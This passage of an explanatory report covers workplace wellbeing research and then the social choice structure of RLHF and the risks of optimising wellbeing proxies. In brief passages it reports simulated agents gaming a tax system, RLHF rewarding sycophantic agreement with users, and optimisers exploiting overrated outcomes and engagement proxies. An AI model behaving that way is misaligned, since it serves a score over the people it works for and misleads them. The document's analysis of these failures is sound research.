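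Hackman and Oldham expected enriched work to do more for people with a strong need for growth, meaning a desire to learn and develop at work. Oldham, Hackman and Pearce tested this on 201 bank employees in 25 clerical jobs in *Conditions under which employees respond positively to enriched work* (1976). Among the quarter of employees with the strongest need for growth, the correlation between a job's enrichment score and supervisors' ratings of performance was 0.25. Among the quarter with the weakest, it was zero. For salary, adjusted for length of service, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.03. Performance and salary both matter more directly to the bank than to its clerks. For motivation, which is closer to wellbeing, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.21. Of the three differences, only the one for salary was statistically significant.

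Later studies reached different conclusions. Spector (1985), in *Higher Order Need Strength as a Moderator*, combined 20 samples and found some evidence for the prediction, most clearly for job satisfaction. But Tiegs, Tetrick and Fried (1992), in *Growth Need Strength and Context Satisfactions as Moderators*, found no such effect on job satisfaction or motivation among 6,405 employees in a wide range of occupations. They criticise earlier studies for using small samples and for comparing correlations between subgroups. A correlation depends on how much jobs vary within each subgroup, so a lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean that enriched work benefits that subgroup less. Wörtler, Van Yperen and Barelds (2019), in *Do individual differences in need strength moderate the relations*, still described the research on need strength at work as small and inconsistent.

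The larger study deserves more weight, so any difference is probably modest. People can still want different jobs, and the pay experiments show that they do. But a questionnaire about the need for growth seems a poor basis for deciding which employees should get the dull work.

### What people lose without work

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that employment supplies five things besides income: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a share in a collective purpose, an identity, and regular activity. David Fryer replied that unemployment also harms people by taking away control over their own lives. The two theories have different implications for policy, because a secure income would restore some of the control Fryer had in mind but wouldn't provide the daily structure Jahoda described.

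It is hard to separate the effects of work from the effects of its pay in ordinary data, because people who lose a job also lose their wages. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, separated them with an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Some of the 745 participants received a weekly payment, others received work with about the same pay, and a control group received neither. Work raised psychological and social wellbeing substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues report that the cash did not improve these measures, although the weekly payment was more than twice what participants had in savings. The benefits of work were concentrated among men.

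The study's design makes it unusually good evidence that work can matter apart from income. It is weaker evidence about people elsewhere, because refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill a day. People with more to do might miss a job less.

In Austria, a richer country, the town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident in October 2020. The town includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied mass unemployment in the 1930s. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, divided participants into matched pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start first. The programme improved economic and non-economic wellbeing, though not physical health, and long-term unemployment in the town fell sharply. Kasy and Lehner explain that the jobs were voluntary and tailored to each person. The results therefore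 support offering people suitable work, but they are not evidence for requiring people to take whatever work there is.

### How few hours are enough

If work is good for people partly because it gives them structure and company, a few hours a week might provide most of the benefit. Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues examined this in *A shorter working week for everyone*, using British survey data on almost 85,000 people from 2009 to 2018. They compared each person with themselves at other times, which removes the influence of fixed traits such as a cheerful temperament, and held household income constant. The table shows the estimated changes when unemployed people moved into work.

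| Group and measure | Up to 8 hours a week | 36 to 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Men, mental health (scale of 0 to 36) | +1.11 | +1.78 |
| Women, mental health (scale of 0 to 36) | +0.93 | +1.16 |
| Men, life satisfaction (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.52 | +0.40 |
| Women, life satisfaction (scale of 1 to 7) | +0.06 | +0.05 |

On these figures, a day's work a week gave men about three fifths of the mental-health benefit of a full-time job and gave women four fifths. But men who had been out of the labour force, for example because of illness, showed no detectable gain in mental health until they worked more than 32 hours a week, and women's life satisfaction rose detectably only at 20 to 24 hours. Among people already in work, no number of hours was clearly best.

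Kamerāde and colleagues conclude that about one day a week is an effective dose on average, but the estimate is less precise than this suggests. For unemployed men, the 95% range for the effect of a very short job runs from about 0.2 to 2.0 points, so it could provide a small part of the full-time benefit or all of it. As with noise in Ana and Ben's office, the average effect could also be flat even if people differ widely, with some doing best on 10 hours and others on 40. And because the comparison holds household income constant, it leaves out the most obvious drawback of working one day a week, which is lower pay.

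### Six night shifts

An employer that knew exactly how its workers differ would still have to decide how to act on those differences. Suppose a clinic must fill six night shifts, and each night worked lowers Hal's wellbeing by 1 unit, Ida's by 4 and Jon's by 5, however many nights they have already worked. The units are comparable between workers by assumption. Differences this large are realistic, since applicants at the upper quartile in the call-centre experiment would have paid three times as much as those at the lower quartile to avoid the employer's schedule.

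| Aim | Nights for Hal, Ida and Jon | Burdens | Total burden | Heaviest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least total burden | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Least heavy worst burden | 5, 1, 0 | 5, 4, 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Most equal burdens | 4, 1, 1 | 4, 4, 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Equal nights | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 8, 10 | 20 | 10 |

The second aim is a version of maximin applied to burdens. It doesn't select a single roster, because the roster in the third row has the same heaviest burden, and so does giving Hal five nights and Jon one. Of the tied rosters, the table lists the one with the lowest total burden for this aim.

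The Pareto principle doesn't rank any of these rosters above another, because one worker can lose a night only if a colleague gains one. Most workplaces would start from equal nights, which is the easiest arrangement to defend to staff but has by far the worst total. Hal may also feel it is unfair to be assigned six nights for sleeping well during the day.

Paying Hal changes this. Moving from equal nights to six for Hal leaves him 4 units worse off and Ida and Jon a total of 18 units better off. If Ida and Jon pay Hal an amount worth more than 4 units and less than 18, and divide it suitably between them, all three end up better off. The clinic could get the same result by offering a night bonus that only Hal finds attractive.

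So far we have assumed that the clinic knows the true burdens. If it has to ask, Hal has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the clinic minimises the total reported burden, and Hal reports 4.5 instead of 1. Ida now appears to mind nights least and gets all six, so the true total rises from 6 to 24. Next month Ida will report 6. If the form has a maximum of 10, everyone will soon report 10, and the clinic will learn nothing from the answers. Exaggerating also works under the two middle rules, which both give each worker two nights if Hal reports 5. Only the equal-nights rule gives nobody a reason to lie, because it ignores what people report.

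One remedy is to give each worker the same number of points to spread over the shifts they want to avoid. This shows whether Ida minds Sundays more than Tuesdays, but not whether she minds nights more than Hal does. Another remedy is an auction of the kind the economist William Vickrey devised. The clinic gives the nights to whoever reports the lowest burden and pays that person the second-lowest report for each night. If everyone is honest, Hal works six nights and receives 4 units for each, or 24 units for a total burden of 6. He has no reason to lie, because reporting anything up to 4 would bring him the same payment and reporting more would lose him the nights. To get honest reports, the clinic pays him 18 units more than his burden.

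### Optimising a simulated economy

*The AI Economist* (2022), by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues, applies the same exercise to taxes, using simulated workers who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers learn by trial and error how to earn money without too much effort, while a planner learns which income tax rates score highest on a stated social objective. In one version, the objective was productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, which is 1 if all incomes are the same and 0 if one worker has all the income.

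In a 2020 version of the study, the planner's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over taxes from a leading economic formula. The simulated workers also learned to game the system, for example by alternating between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

The objective counts income but not effort, so two tax systems that led to the same incomes would score the same even if one required twice as much labour. A second version avoided this problem by adding up the workers' own utilities, with more weight on the poor. But although the workers differed in skill, they all disliked effort equally, so the planner never faced a choice like the one between Hal and Jon.

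*LLM Economist*, a 2025 successor by Seth Karten, Wenzhe Li and colleagues, simulates workers with language models. Each model receives a description of a person, sampled to match US income and demographic statistics, and chooses how much that person works based on preferences expressed in words. Another language model proposes tax rates. In simulations with up to 100 workers, this method found taxes that produced more total welfare than the standard formula did.

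This allows much richer differences between workers. However, the preferences are a language model's idea of what, say, a 45-year-old electrician would want. In the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, sex, income and education barely predicted what people value, so a population built from such descriptions could match workers' preferences on average but get individual workers' preferences wrong.

### Aims for an economy that needs little human labour

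All of this evidence comes from economies that need most adults to work. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy that doesn't, because computers can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In the long run, machines do everything that growth depends on, though people may keep some of the remaining jobs. A worker's wage approaches the cost of the computing power needed to do their work, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. Employment and income would then be separate goals, because a government could achieve full employment and still leave most people with a tiny share of what the economy produces.

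An income guarantee would deal with that directly, but it needs funding. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood point out that wages are a main tax base of modern states. They suggest relying more on consumption taxes and eventually taxing AI systems that act on their own behalf. The experiment in Bangladesh suggests a second difficulty, since work relieved harms that cash alone did not.

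For this reason some economists take job guarantees seriously. In slides from 2023, Kasy and Lehner name job guarantees and basic income as the two leading proposals for a new safety net. Kamerāde and colleagues prefer a third option, in which everyone who wants paid work keeps some and the normal working week shrinks, perhaps to the 15 hours that John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930. People could take the extra free time as shorter days or as several two-month holidays a year.

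The central disagreement is about why unemployment hurts. If it hurts because people need structure and company, then a society without jobs must find another source of both. If it hurts because the unemployed feel useless when everyone else is working, much of the harm might disappear once hardly anyone has a job. Existing studies can't settle this, because they compare people with and without work in societies where work is normal. Retirement suggests that how people see themselves relative to others matters, since many stop working at 67 without feeling that they have failed.

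In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes losing the need to work for a living from a deeper redundancy, in which technology does everything else better too, including keeping people fit and bringing up their children. Even hobbies would then lose much of their practical point. He answers that people would still have pleasure, absorbing experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that they set themselves or take on through traditions and commitments to others. The philosopher John Danaher had reached a partly similar view in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), arguing that work as currently organised is bad for many people, that they should welcome its end, and that games could supply much of the challenge it now provides.

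People can abandon an invented purpose as soon as it becomes tedious. Jahoda thought a job helps partly because it makes people do things whether or not they feel like it. The online workers who wanted someone else to fix their hours seem to have understood that this helps them. Commitments to other people address this problem better than private projects, because a team that needs a goalkeeper on Saturday can hold someone to a purpose much as an employer does. But some people will find that a game can't replace being needed, and nothing in the evidence suggests they are mistaken.

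Since people differ this much, the natural proposal is to let them choose between a job, a shorter week and no paid work, with enough income in each case. Most of the research here supports that over any single target. But the value of each option depends partly on what other people choose. If most of a firm's staff choose free time, those who stay for the companionship lose some of it, and the widower can keep chatting to customers only while enough of them prefer a shop with a person at the till.

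## How AI training combines conflicting preferences

The standard way of training AI assistants is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs use it. A clinic that asks Hal, Ida and Jon how much they mind night shifts knows who gave each answer, but RLHF loses that information early on. It turns many people's judgements into one score, so it contains a rule for combining their preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that such training can implement a particular voting rule even when its designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

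### From many people's choices to one score

RLHF has three main steps:

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person, called an annotator, picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts.
2. Developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices.
3. They train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved before.

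The second step usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that someone picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives more than 99%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

The wellbeing measure w(a, R) includes each person's preference, but r depends only on the prompt and the answer, so differences between people disappear. If 60 of 100 annotators pick A, the fitted scores are the same as if one person had compared the two answers 100 times and picked A 60 times. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical user". Treating annotators as one person is harmless when they are checking arithmetic, because there is a right answer and most disagreement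 is error. It is much worse when they disagree about how blunt to be with someone who has just failed an exam.

The third step can then magnify a small majority. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives a formula for the ideal result of the training. An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(k × r), where r is the answer's score and k is how hard the developers push towards high scores. If 60% of annotators pick answer A over answer B, A's score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If the model was originally equally likely to give either answer, it will give A 60% of the time at k = 1, which matches the annotators, but 98% of the time at k = 10.

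A model's responses can therefore vary much less than the preferences of the people who trained it. Halpern and colleagues cite several studies in which this kind of training reduced the diversity of responses. They add that many developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which removes the other 40 people's disagreement from its training data.

### Sixty mild preferences and forty strong ones

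Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, and would each gain 1 unit of wellbeing from getting A instead of B. The other 40 strongly prefer B, and would each gain 5 units from getting it instead. We assume the units are comparable between people. Giving everyone A produces a total gain of 60, and giving everyone B produces 200.

Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score. A utilitarian would say that training has favored the wrong answer, because the annotators reported which answer they prefer but not by how much.

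People sometimes pick the answer they like less, and how often they do so carries some information about how strong their preference is. Suppose they choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, with each person's gain from their preferred answer as the difference in score between the two answers. The 60 then pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40 pick B more than 99% of the time. A wins about 44% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score after all. A would score higher only if its supporters picked it more than about five times in six. Careful annotators therefore produce a worse result here than careless ones, because only slips show that a preference is weak.

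Inconsistent choices don't always let a minority with stronger preferences win. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of people mildly prefer A. Even though people sometimes pick the option they like less, A wins at least 51% of comparisons, however much the other 30% would gain from B. In a group of 100, if those 30 people would each gain 10 from B and the other 70 would each gain 1 from A, B's total benefit is 300 to A's 70, but A still gets the higher score. Nobody can pick B more than 100% of the time, so beyond a certain point a stronger preference makes no further difference to the data.

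Aouad and colleagues also show that, under certain statistical assumptions about the answers people compare, the fitted score is an average of people's preferences that gives less weight to those who choose most predictably. Their remedy changes the fitting so that it depends only on which answer in each pair should win, not on the margin. In simulations with artificial people modelled on real ones, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But the guarantee requires people's preferences to be spread symmetrically around the average, and those of the 60 and the 40 aren't. If they choose consistently, the new method also favours A.

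### The voting rule inside the reward model

When there are more than two answers, the fitted scores rank them in the same order as a Borda count. An answer's Borda score here is how often annotators prefer it to another answer drawn at random. For an exact match, Halpern and colleagues require that the developers know the true split of opinion on every pair of answers to a prompt, and that the reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.

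In the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so the answer that wins most often must have the highest score.

Borda counts violate Arrow's independence condition, and language models make this failure easy to trigger. Suppose everyone in the earlier example of the 60 and the 40 chooses consistently, and the answers now include B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse. The 60 rank the answers A, B, B′, and the 40 rank them B, B′, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats B′ every time, so it averages 70% and ranks first. Adding a slightly worse paraphrase of A would have helped A in the same way.

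A model can paraphrase an answer any number of times, so the winning answer may depend on which answers the developers sampled. One proposed fix gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but someone then has to define how similar two answers must be to count.

The Borda rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This could be useful in an objective for wellbeing because it gives minorities some protection, though critics say it rewards bland answers.

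Real reward models don't fully meet the conditions, because they have to score answers that nobody has compared. They use one set of parameters to score all answers, and this can break even the Pareto principle. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features of each answer can rank answer B above answer A even when every annotator prefers A. The parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may still misrank a pair on which every annotator agrees. Such cases may be rare, but no standard voting rule allows them.

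### How far the result can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility any model could give people divided by the average utility the trained model gives them, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

The analysis assumes that there is one prompt, that comparisons are unlimited, and that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. It also assumes that people choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, using their own utilities multiplied by β, a number that measures how reliably they pick what they prefer. At β = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

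If each person makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5. An example shows why. A fifth of people value answer X at 1 and every other answer at 0, and the rest value X at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks X, and the majority picks against it only 62% of the time, so every pair of answers splits almost exactly 50–50. The average utility is 0.2 for X and 0.08 for the others, but the data look like coin tosses and give no hint of which answer is X.

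Collecting more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of people in a group and how strong each type's preferences are. How long people take to choose also gives some indication of how strong their preferences are.

RLHF does worse than the best possible guarantee. If developers put no limit on how far the model can move from its original behaviour, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With such a limit, which developers normally impose, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when nearly all the recorded comparisons compare A or B with a third answer, C, which the original model almost never gives. The scores of A and B then mostly reflect how each does against C. A tiny group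 that loves B can lift B's score above A's, even though A is much better on average, and the limit keeps the model from switching to C.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces the exponential loss to this mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model gives. It finds that without the mismatch, a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores has distortion within a constant factor of the best possible. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons on the model's own outputs. But even the best possible guarantee allows people to lose more than half of the available benefit at β = 5. No method that learns only which answer people pick can recover how strongly people feel in the example with X.

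### Welfare as a direction

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from individual preferences instead of pooled ones. It assumes that people judge an answer by a fixed list of features, and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A model's "impact" is how much more or less of each feature it delivers, on average, than choosing between answers at random would.

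Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and a model's impact is +2 on detail and −1 on warmth. Ana gives detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, so her welfare is 1 × 2 − 3 × 1 = −1, and she would be better off with random choices. Ben's weights are 2 and 1, so his welfare is 3, and their total welfare is 2. Mixing two models gives an impact between theirs, so the set of achievable impacts is convex. The model with the greatest total welfare is the one whose impact lies farthest in the direction of everyone's summed weights, and finding it is an easy kind of problem.

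In this framework, an RLHF model that answers in proportion to its fitted probabilities has the same average effects as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice, provided that training and use involve the same questions. If the 60 and the 40 choose consistently, the model would give A 60% of the time, for an expected total of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 200 = 116. Pushing it further towards high scores, at k = 10, would lower the total to about 62.

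Nobody can gain by lying when the AI follows a random annotator. Unlike Hal, an annotator who only picks an answer has nothing to exaggerate. But the rule can lose almost all the available welfare when a few people care a great deal about something that most people mildly oppose. Wojtowicz and colleagues examined four sets of real preferences, covering kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. This pattern didn't arise in any of them, and the loss was limited.

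Their method also lets a planner set a minimum welfare for each person and maximise total welfare subject to it. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. If the choice between A and B were the only question, guaranteeing that nobody does worse than under a coin toss would force the planner to toss the coin, for a total of 130. Across many questions, a minimum reduces the total by less, because someone who loses on one question can win on another.

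The chatbot data covered 2,387 annotators. RLHF, the random-annotator rule and even the model that maximised total welfare each left some of them worse off than random choices would have. Floors removed these losses but lowered the average, and most of that drop came from accommodating the preferences of a small number of people. All these results depend on the list of features, because a preference for something missing from the list can't be counted. For the chatbot data, the list had only 15 entries.

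### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several methods to the 60 and the 40, assuming that everyone chooses consistently.

| Method | Answers given | Total gain | What developers need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF at k = 10 | A 98% of the time | 62 | How people's choices split |
| Lottery rule | Always A | 60 | How people's choices split |
| Random annotator | A 60% of the time | 116 | How people's choices split |
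| Protecting the worse-off group | A five times in six | 83 | Each group's gains, on a common scale |
| Highest total from one model | Always B | 200 | Everyone's gains, on a common scale |
| Separate models | A for the 60, B for the 40 | 260 | Who prefers which answer |

The lottery rule in the table is Nash learning from human feedback. It skips the reward model and looks for a way of answering that no rival would beat in more than half of head-to-head comparisons. When majorities form a cycle, as they did over the shift patterns of Ana, Ben and Cleo, it gives each option a third of the time instead of breaking the cycle arbitrarily. It also achieves the best possible distortion. But when a majority prefers A to every alternative, it always gives A, which gives it the lowest total in this example. This is compatible with the distortion guarantee, which weakens as β grows and provides no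 protection when people choose with perfect consistency.

*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool that offers a short list of options to people who have different preferences and sometimes misjudge what they want. The highest average benefit always comes from a tool with no randomness, but in some cases only a randomised tool leaves every type of person better off than choosing alone.

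A method that protects the worse-off group maximises the benefit to whichever group gains less. Here it gives A five times in six, so each person's expected gain is 5/6 of a unit. It favours the people with the mild preference because they have less to gain from any answer. If we measured gains from a coin toss instead of from the less-liked answer, the same rule would choose the coin toss. So the method requires comparing how much different people gain, and their choices between answers don't provide that comparison. It still produces one model for everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that training designed for diverse preferences stops being pluralistic if it ends by reducing several acceptable answers to one target.

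Separate models do best by a wide margin, for the same reason that separate rooms did for Ana and Ben. Nobody has to compare strengths of preference, but developers must know which group a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for overlapping groups, where a young parent who works from home belongs to several at once. The method uses one comparison per person to learn a single policy that adapts to each user's combination of groups.

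They tested it on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups were everyone, and subgroups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.12 when the four coffees were served at random, and 1.28 with Nash learning. Nash learning, which learned one answer for the whole population, therefore did worse for that group than serving coffees at random.

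Coffee may be a favourable case for training separate models for different groups. Groups can improve on a single model only if they predict preferences, and demographic groups predicted them poorly in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues. Another approach fits a small set of reward models without choosing groups in advance, so that their combined choices reproduce the observed split. For example, one model might favour A with a weight of 60% and another might favour B with a weight of 40%. This preserves the disagreement, but developers still need a way to decide which model should answer a particular user.

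Personalized methods go furthest in accommodating different preferences because they fit a reward model to each user. No one compares enough answers to train a reward model from their own choices alone, so these methods describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on shared reward models, and estimate those numbers from a handful of choices. This works only to the extent that people differ along a few common dimensions. Personalization could also narrow what people see and reinforce what they already believe, and Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit it for that reason.

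*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that even a model trained on many viewpoints may abandon all but the user's own during a conversation, because RLHF tends to reward agreement. Better aggregation can't fix this related problem. Personal models can give two users different advice about coffee, but they can't settle questions whose answers affect other people, such as which patient should get a hospital's only available kidney.

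### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that all these methods aim at the wrong target. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference can change with the context, and some options may have no ranking at all.
2. A general-purpose assistant works in so many contexts that even one user has no fixed set of preferences for it to match. Its target should instead be the ideal of a good assistant.
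3. Combining many people's preferences makes matters worse. The total may track neither welfare nor what is morally acceptable, and people have reason to misreport. It also mixes up different kinds of judgement, such as which answer is less harmful and which one an annotator would rather have.
4. Each AI system should therefore meet standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate them.

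Suppose 60 customers of an online pharmacy prefer an answer that leaves out a drug's side effects, and 40 want to know about them. The pharmacy's chatbot should decide what to include as a pharmacist would, by following the standards of the role rather than the majority's preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another.

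One objection is that negotiating standards raises the same problem again, because people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues make this point about constitutions, the written principles that some developers use in training. Somebody has to combine people's views on the principles, and somebody has to use discretion when two principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that asking people which rules they could all accept is different from adding up what each of them wants. That seems right, and people who prefer different answers may well agree that a pharmacist should mention side effects. But if people can't agree on the rules, the developer has to decide.

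*Position* (2026), a paper that urges developers to align AI with human aspirations instead of human flaws, also criticizes matching preferences but leaves less open to negotiation. It puts a floor of non-negotiable objectives first, and acknowledges that this rules out a vast range of preferences people actually have. Such a floor would protect the 40 pharmacy customers even if the other 60 wanted to negotiate the warning away. The floor also gives a great deal of power to whoever writes it. But as Wojtowicz and colleagues point out when discussing their own welfare floors, RLHF already gives similar power, less visibly, to whoever recruits the annotators.

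Standards also leave many choices open. The standard of being a good assistant doesn't determine whether to be blunt or gentle with someone who has failed an exam, except perhaps by requiring the assistant to consider what would help that person. Standards may therefore work best as constraints, like the staffing rules in Suita, with the remaining answers ranked by some measure of what is good for each user.

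## What happens when AI systems are optimised for wellbeing measures

To rank answers by what is good for each user, a developer has to measure that benefit, nearly always through a proxy. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives everyday examples of proxies, such as counting steps when we care about health and measuring GDP when we care about welfare. A proxy can follow the benefit closely until a system starts optimising for the proxy.

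Suppose a company wants its app to help lonely people. It can't observe loneliness, so it counts how often users open the app. Training then favours whatever raises the count, such as ending every chat with a question about the user's plans for tomorrow. Users come back more often, some because the app helps them and others because it has replaced the friends they used to ring. The next round of training uses data from these visits and counts both groups as successes.

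### What the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the AI system's objective includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could cut that attribute further and spend the resources on one the objective includes.

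Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and community wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. Suppose the feed starts out diverse and friendly, and no attribute can fall below zero.

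| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and community wellbeing, each | Designers' score | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers' score rises throughout. If they stopped a trial partway, they would correctly conclude that the system had made things better, but letting it continue would leave things worse than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an attribute omitted from the score can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for it.

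The model assumes that the attributes compete and that the system is powerful enough to use up available resources. But many good things occur together (an app that helps people sleep will probably improve their mood), and a weak system may never get past the middle row. The result is more worrying for people with unusual needs, since designers are most likely to omit what only a minority values. An objective built from the most popular goods might leave out variety, which matters most to people who would choose a psychologically rich life. One remedy in the paper is to revise the objective as results come in, so that designers could add diversity once they saw it falling.

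### The right list with the wrong weights

Including everything people care about in the objective isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that reward every attribute people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. An outcome is efficient if raising one attribute would always mean lowering another. When the possible outcomes are bounded, any efficient outcome, however bad, scores highest under some objective of this kind. For example, a restaurant's AI system might be rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction, and still serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

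How much a person loses depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose someone values a unit of free time twice as much as a unit of income.

| Weights in the objective | Value to this person if the squares of the two goods add up to 100 | Value to this person if the two goods add up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: free time counts double | 22.4 | 20 |
| Reversed: income counts double | 17.9 | 10 |
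| Free time left out | 10 | 10 |

In the middle column, each extra unit of income takes more free time than the last, so even an objective with reversed weights leaves the person some of both. In the last column, each unit of income takes one unit of free time, so any objective that puts slightly more weight on income leaves this person no free time. Benjamin and colleagues found that Americans' weights on the same aspect of life often differ severalfold, so one set of weights for everyone will be wrong for many people, though whether that matters much depends on which column they are in.

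A single error in a learned objective can lead an AI system to choose the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues describe a system that controls two railway switches, with four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. A system that has learned the first three values perfectly but gives the crash a 1 will choose the crash. Because an optimiser searches for the highest score, it finds the outcomes that the objective overrates, however rare they are, so testing average accuracy is weak protection. Cross and colleagues show only that such objectives exist, and don't estimate how often training would produce one.

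*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the subtler mistake of giving a small reward for a step on the way to the goal. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward, followed by a long stretch with none. A system that also gets a twentieth of that reward for each moment it spends at the intermediate step does best by staying there. A dating app could have the same problem. If it scores 100 when a couple forms and leaves, and 5 for each day a user spends chatting to matches, then a user who chats for three weeks without finding a partner adds more to the score than a couple does.

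### When people do what they don't want to do

Much of the data behind these objectives records behaviour, and people often do things they wish they didn't. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away, though refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine.

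Their model gives each user two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user moves on to the next one without making a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows about the impulsive one.

Suppose each item takes time worth 1 unit. The item itself is worth 2 units until the user has had enough, and nothing after that. A worthwhile item then adds 1 to the user's wellbeing and a surplus item subtracts 1. If p is the chance that the user continues to the next item on impulse, they will see p/(1 − p) surplus items on average before leaving.

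| User and feed | p | Worthwhile items | Surplus items | Length of visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, plain feed | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Ana, tempting feed | 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Ana, very tempting feed | 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Ben, very tempting feed | 0.5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 17 |

As the feed becomes more tempting, Ana's visits get longer and do her less good. At p = 0.95 a visit would leave her 9 units worse off, so her reflective self deletes the app. Someone who tracked only the length of her visits would see steady success until she suddenly left, with no apparent reason. Ben gets a great deal out of the same feed, but in the logs his visits look exactly like Ana's at p = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues mention this kind of difference when they note that some people can't stop eating nuts and others can.

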